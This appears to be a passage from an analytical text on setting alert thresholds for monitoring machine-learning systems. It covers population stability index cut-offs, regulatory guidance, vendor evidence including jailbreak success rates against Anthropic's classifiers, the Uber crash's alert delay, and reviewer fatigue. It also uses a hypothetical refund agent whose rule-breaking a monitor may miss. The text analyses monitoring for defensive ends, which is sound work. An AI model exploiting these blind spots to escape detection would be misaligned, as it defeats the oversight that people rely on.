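*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems in use. They relied heavily on statistical metrics with thresholds to detect falling accuracy or changes in the data, and often used a basic threshold to detect slow responses.

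Only about a third of the participants answered the question about difficulties. Extra work and expense, including alert fatigue (when people start ignoring warnings after many false alarms), made up 40% of the difficulties they described. Setting up the monitor, including choosing metrics, setting thresholds and balancing competing aims, made up another 31%. The survey gives no figures on how participants chose their thresholds, so we can't tell how many had calculated a cost or an error rate.

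The 77% figure may overstate how common monitoring is. The researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn messages and a paid panel, and people who monitor their systems may have been more willing to answer. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring.

In the same survey, 40% of participants said that finding and fixing a problem took at least three days, and for some it took more than a week. If most of that time goes on the repair, a threshold that triggers a warning an hour sooner will make little difference.

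*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a larger study involving five of the same researchers, reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and many of the rest were suppliers' websites. The review found that software usually runs the checks and sends the alerts, while people choose most of the metrics by hand. Nineteen sources reported trouble deciding between competing aims, such as catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms, but only nine offered any help. The review lists the balance between false alarms and missed failures as an open problem.

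*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri) sorts monitoring metrics into seven categories: data, models, infrastructure, development processes, business results, users and the field in which the system is used. It doesn't attempt a complete list, because software engineers already had thousands of metrics by 2000.

Practitioners often lack the information they need to set a threshold. To set one that permits a fixed false-alarm rate, they need cases that somebody has confirmed as acceptable, but 15 of the sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues reported that correct labels arrive late or never. To set one by weighing consequences, they need to know how a technical metric relates to those consequences. Ten sources described making that link as a problem, and only three addressed it. A conventional cut-off requires neither kind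 of information, which probably explains much of its appeal.

### The 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs

One well-documented convention comes from banking. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and regularly check whether their current applicants still resemble the ones for whom they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts applicants into categories, such as bands of credit score, and computes

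PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p),

where p is a category's share of the original applicants and q is its share of the current ones. In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) point out that this is a symmetrical form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the sum of the divergences in the two directions.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 work by Lewis. In an example, Lewis treated a PSI below 0.10 as needing no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 as a material change that might require a new model. Lewis did not connect these cut-offs to any specific size of shift or adjust them for the number of applicants.

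Large changes can stay below the cut-offs. Suppose 50% of the refund agent's requests used to be small, 30% medium and 20% large, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The share of large requests has doubled, but the PSI is 0.24, just below the upper cut-off. The index is even less sensitive to changes in the rate of rare events. If the agent's rate of rule-breaking rises from 1% to 3%, the PSI is only 0.022. The rate would have to reach about 6.3% before the index crossed 0.10, and 11% before it crossed 0.25.

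In small samples, the index has the opposite problem. If the population hasn't changed, the average PSI of a sample is about (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of categories and n is the number of cases. With ten categories, this is 0.018 for 500 cases but 0.18 for 50, so a sample of 50 cases will usually have a PSI above the lower cut-off even when the population hasn't changed.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper cut-off on a million simulated samples for each combination of sample size and shift. These are the shares of samples that reached 0.25 with ten categories of equal size:

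| Cases in the sample | No change in the population | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

A bank that uses the upper cut-off therefore accepts a false-alarm rate of 24% for one portfolio and almost zero for another, without having chosen either rate. This problem arises in practice because some banks report portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers.

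Potgieter and colleagues also treat the last column as a failure, since the index rarely triggers a new model in large samples even after a moderate shift. This criticism is less convincing, because a true PSI of 0.1 is below 0.25 and so calls for an investigation at most under Lewis's scheme. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the PSI more accurate. Whether a shift of that size should lead to a new model depends on its consequences for the bank, which the simulation does not include.

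### Alternatives to the fixed cut-offs

One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the sample size n and the number of categories, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes. When nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For ten categories and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 16.9/n, which is 0.34 for 50 cases, 0.034 for 500 and 0.0017 for 10,000. This keeps the false-alarm rate the same for every portfolio, but a bank with 10,000 applicants would have to investigate changes too small to matter.

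Potgieter and colleagues therefore have the bank state the largest change it can tolerate in any category's share, such as five percentage points, and test whether the actual change exceeds it. This resembles the tolerance in Richter and colleagues' test for changes in language models. It also lets the bank relate the threshold to its effect on defaults. Suppose a bank has five grades of borrower with default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which sum to 30%. If no grade's share changes by more than five points, the expected default rate of the whole portfolio can change by at most 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 percentage points, and the bank can decide whether it could absorb that.

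Burakov and Sudjianto prefer to keep the PSI and add error bars. They say that most credit teams act on the PSI as if it were exact. In their data on loan applications, the PSI for one variable jumped in April 2020, when lockdown reduced applications to as few as 82 in a week. The error bars were very wide, so they attributed the jump to the small sample. From May the PSI was lower but still elevated, and its error bars excluded zero, so they concluded that the population had changed.

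The error bars help when comparing weeks, but checking whether they exclude zero is a poor test, because the index can't be negative and chance alone pushes it above zero. Burakov and Sudjianto's formula and the chi-squared result together imply that, when nothing has changed, the error bars would exclude zero in about 92% of samples with ten categories, and in the intended 5% with two. A better test is to compare the index with the values that chance would produce for that number of cases and categories.

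The cut-offs have spread despite these problems. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, noted that people use them without considering either type of error rate, although a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the US Federal Reserve. According to *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025), the Bank of Russia has set 0.25 as the highest acceptable PSI. The documentation for the statistics package Minitab, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, uses a lower cut-off, calling a difference severe at 0.2. It sensibly suggests adjusting the thresholds according to how well they correspond to a model's performance. But it also wrongly states that PSI tends to rise with sample size. PSI falls as the sample grows if the population is unchanged.

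A common cut-off lets a supervisor compare banks, needs no estimate of costs, and stops a bank from quietly loosening its own limit after a bad month. A supervisor could keep most of these advantages by fixing a tolerable shift and an error rate for everyone, then calculating each bank's cut-off from the size of its portfolio. Even then, a high PSI would not show that the model was making more mistakes.

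### What official guidance asks of providers

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The article does not specify a metric or threshold, though it required the European Commission to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026.

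Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives more detail in a guide that is not legally binding. Providers should choose indicators on the basis of a risk assessment, give each one a minimum and a maximum acceptable value, and set up alerts for values outside that range. The guide includes these examples:

| Indicator | Example reading | Example of an acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 3% | 0–10% |
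| Share of actual positive cases that the system finds | 90% | 80–100% |
| Average time per prediction | 0.65 seconds | 0.2–2.5 seconds |
| Failed logins per day | 50 | 0–100 |
| Unauthorised changes to files | 1 | none, since a single change is serious |

These ranges describe the AI system, not the monitor. AESIA doesn't say what rates of false alarms and missed violations are permitted for the alerts, or how many predictions a provider should collect before comparing an error rate with its range.

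Two providers could follow the same guidance and have very different numbers of false alarms, depending on how many predictions they check at a time. Suppose a system's true error rate is 8%, which is within the example range. About 21% of batches of 20 predictions will contain more than 10% errors and trigger an alert, compared with about 1% of batches of 1,000.

In its guide, AESIA notes that accuracy could fall from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2% without crossing a fixed minimum of 98%, so it recommends keeping a history of results and looking for trends. CUSUM would detect such trends automatically.

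The guide also recognises that errors may go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a company that uses AI to recommend promotions can't immediately know whether it was right to pass somebody over. AESIA recommends having staff assess a sample of employees under the old procedure and comparing their decisions with the system's. This comparison can reveal mistakes that triggered no alert, but it uses the human decisions as the standard, and those may also be wrong or biased.

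### The figures that developers publish

Suppliers of monitoring tools seldom publish the evidence a buyer would need to choose an operating point. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented an approach or a tool. Of these 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in other controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Most of the 45 were suppliers' claims about their own products.

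Buyers often can't tell from the figures suppliers publish how often a tool raises a false alarm or misses a failure. Coralogix reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports having monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Sentry reports that its customers at Anthropic resolve incidents 20–30% faster, which is an outcome but doesn't measure either kind of error.

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. The review cites the classifiers among the few approaches with a live evaluation. In its 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that they increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a separate test, 4.4% of artificial attacks succeeded with the classifiers, compared with 86% without them.

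The first figure was measured on ordinary traffic, so a service that handled 100,000 similar requests a day could expect about 380 extra refusals. The second was measured on attacks that Anthropic generated for the test, so it doesn't show what share of real attackers would succeed. To estimate precision, a buyer would also need the base rate of attacks.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

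In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. As a result, it predicted just 1.2 seconds before the impact that she would cross the car's path.

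The system then suppressed any response for one second. Uber had designed this delay because its developers worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the system sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

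Uber had reason to fear false alarms, since a car that brakes hard without cause can be hit from behind. Requiring a hazard to persist for a second effectively filters out brief sensor errors. But it also delays detection by a second in every real emergency, and a car at 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres in that time. Uber relied on an attentive operator to respond during the delay, and had no adequate safeguard against inattention.

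The Board gave the operator's distraction, rather than the delay, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. When the system recognised the danger, it was already too late for the braking that Uber permitted to prevent the collision, although braking without the delay could have reduced the car's speed. Uber later removed the delay.

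### When people stop responding

The Uber system relied on a person to respond when the software did not. Monitors that send warnings to human reviewers similarly rely on people to respond, and evidence from medicine gives reason to doubt that they will. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which doctors overrode 49–96% of drug-safety alerts, and others in which 86–99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false.

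Doctors may override a correct alert because they are tired or because they have a good reason to prescribe the drug anyway. The paper nonetheless assumes that the override rate is close to the false alarm rate, so that it can compare its own alerts with earlier systems. The override rates show that doctors often don't do what the alert suggests, but not how many of those decisions were mistakes or whether false alarms caused them. Testing whether false alarms cause overrides would require an experiment that varies the share of false alarms while keeping the cases and the staff the same.

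The distinction matters when estimating what a monitor is worth. For a monitor whose warnings go to people,

share of violations stopped = detection rate × share of correct warnings that people act on,

assuming that acting on a correct warning stops the violation. The refund agent's monitor raises 95 correct warnings a day. If reviewers dismissed 49% of all warnings without checking, they would still act on about 48 of the correct ones. If they dismissed 96%, they would act on about four, and the monitor's 95% detection rate would stop fewer than 4% of violations. Reviewers who could recognise the correct warnings at a glance would lose much less.

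A monitor that detects fewer violations can therefore prevent more of them if reviewers act on a larger share of its warnings. If a stricter threshold cut the refund monitor's detection rate to 60%, but reviewers then acted on half of its correct warnings instead of a tenth, they would stop 30 violations a day instead of about 10. These response rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. The expected-cost rule can account for this change in reviewers' behaviour if the cost of a false alarm includes its effect on how people respond to later warnings.

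Fatigue can have causes other than false alarms. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that people reviewing health data with the help of alerts became fatigued and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also had to choose filters at random, click through several levels to reach the raw data, and find the region responsible by trial and error, problems that better thresholds alone would not have fixed.

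When the alerts turned out to be uninteresting, the same reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set, which reduced their trust in the system. AESIA recommends that a monitor also send regular notices that the AI system is behaving properly. These would at least confirm that the monitor is running, but they would not reveal a bad threshold, because the monitor would use that threshold to decide that the system was behaving properly. Inserting artificial violations, as suggested earlier for measuring missed violations, would test both the monitor and the people who respond to its alerts.

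Operators can also handle warnings differently depending on their strength. In the patient-monitoring study, about 25% of the weaker alerts were correct, compared with 66% of the stronger ones. A hospital could interrupt a doctor only for the stronger alerts and list the others for later review. The study used past records and sent doctors no alerts, so its results show which alerts to prioritise but not whether busy doctors would pay attention to them.
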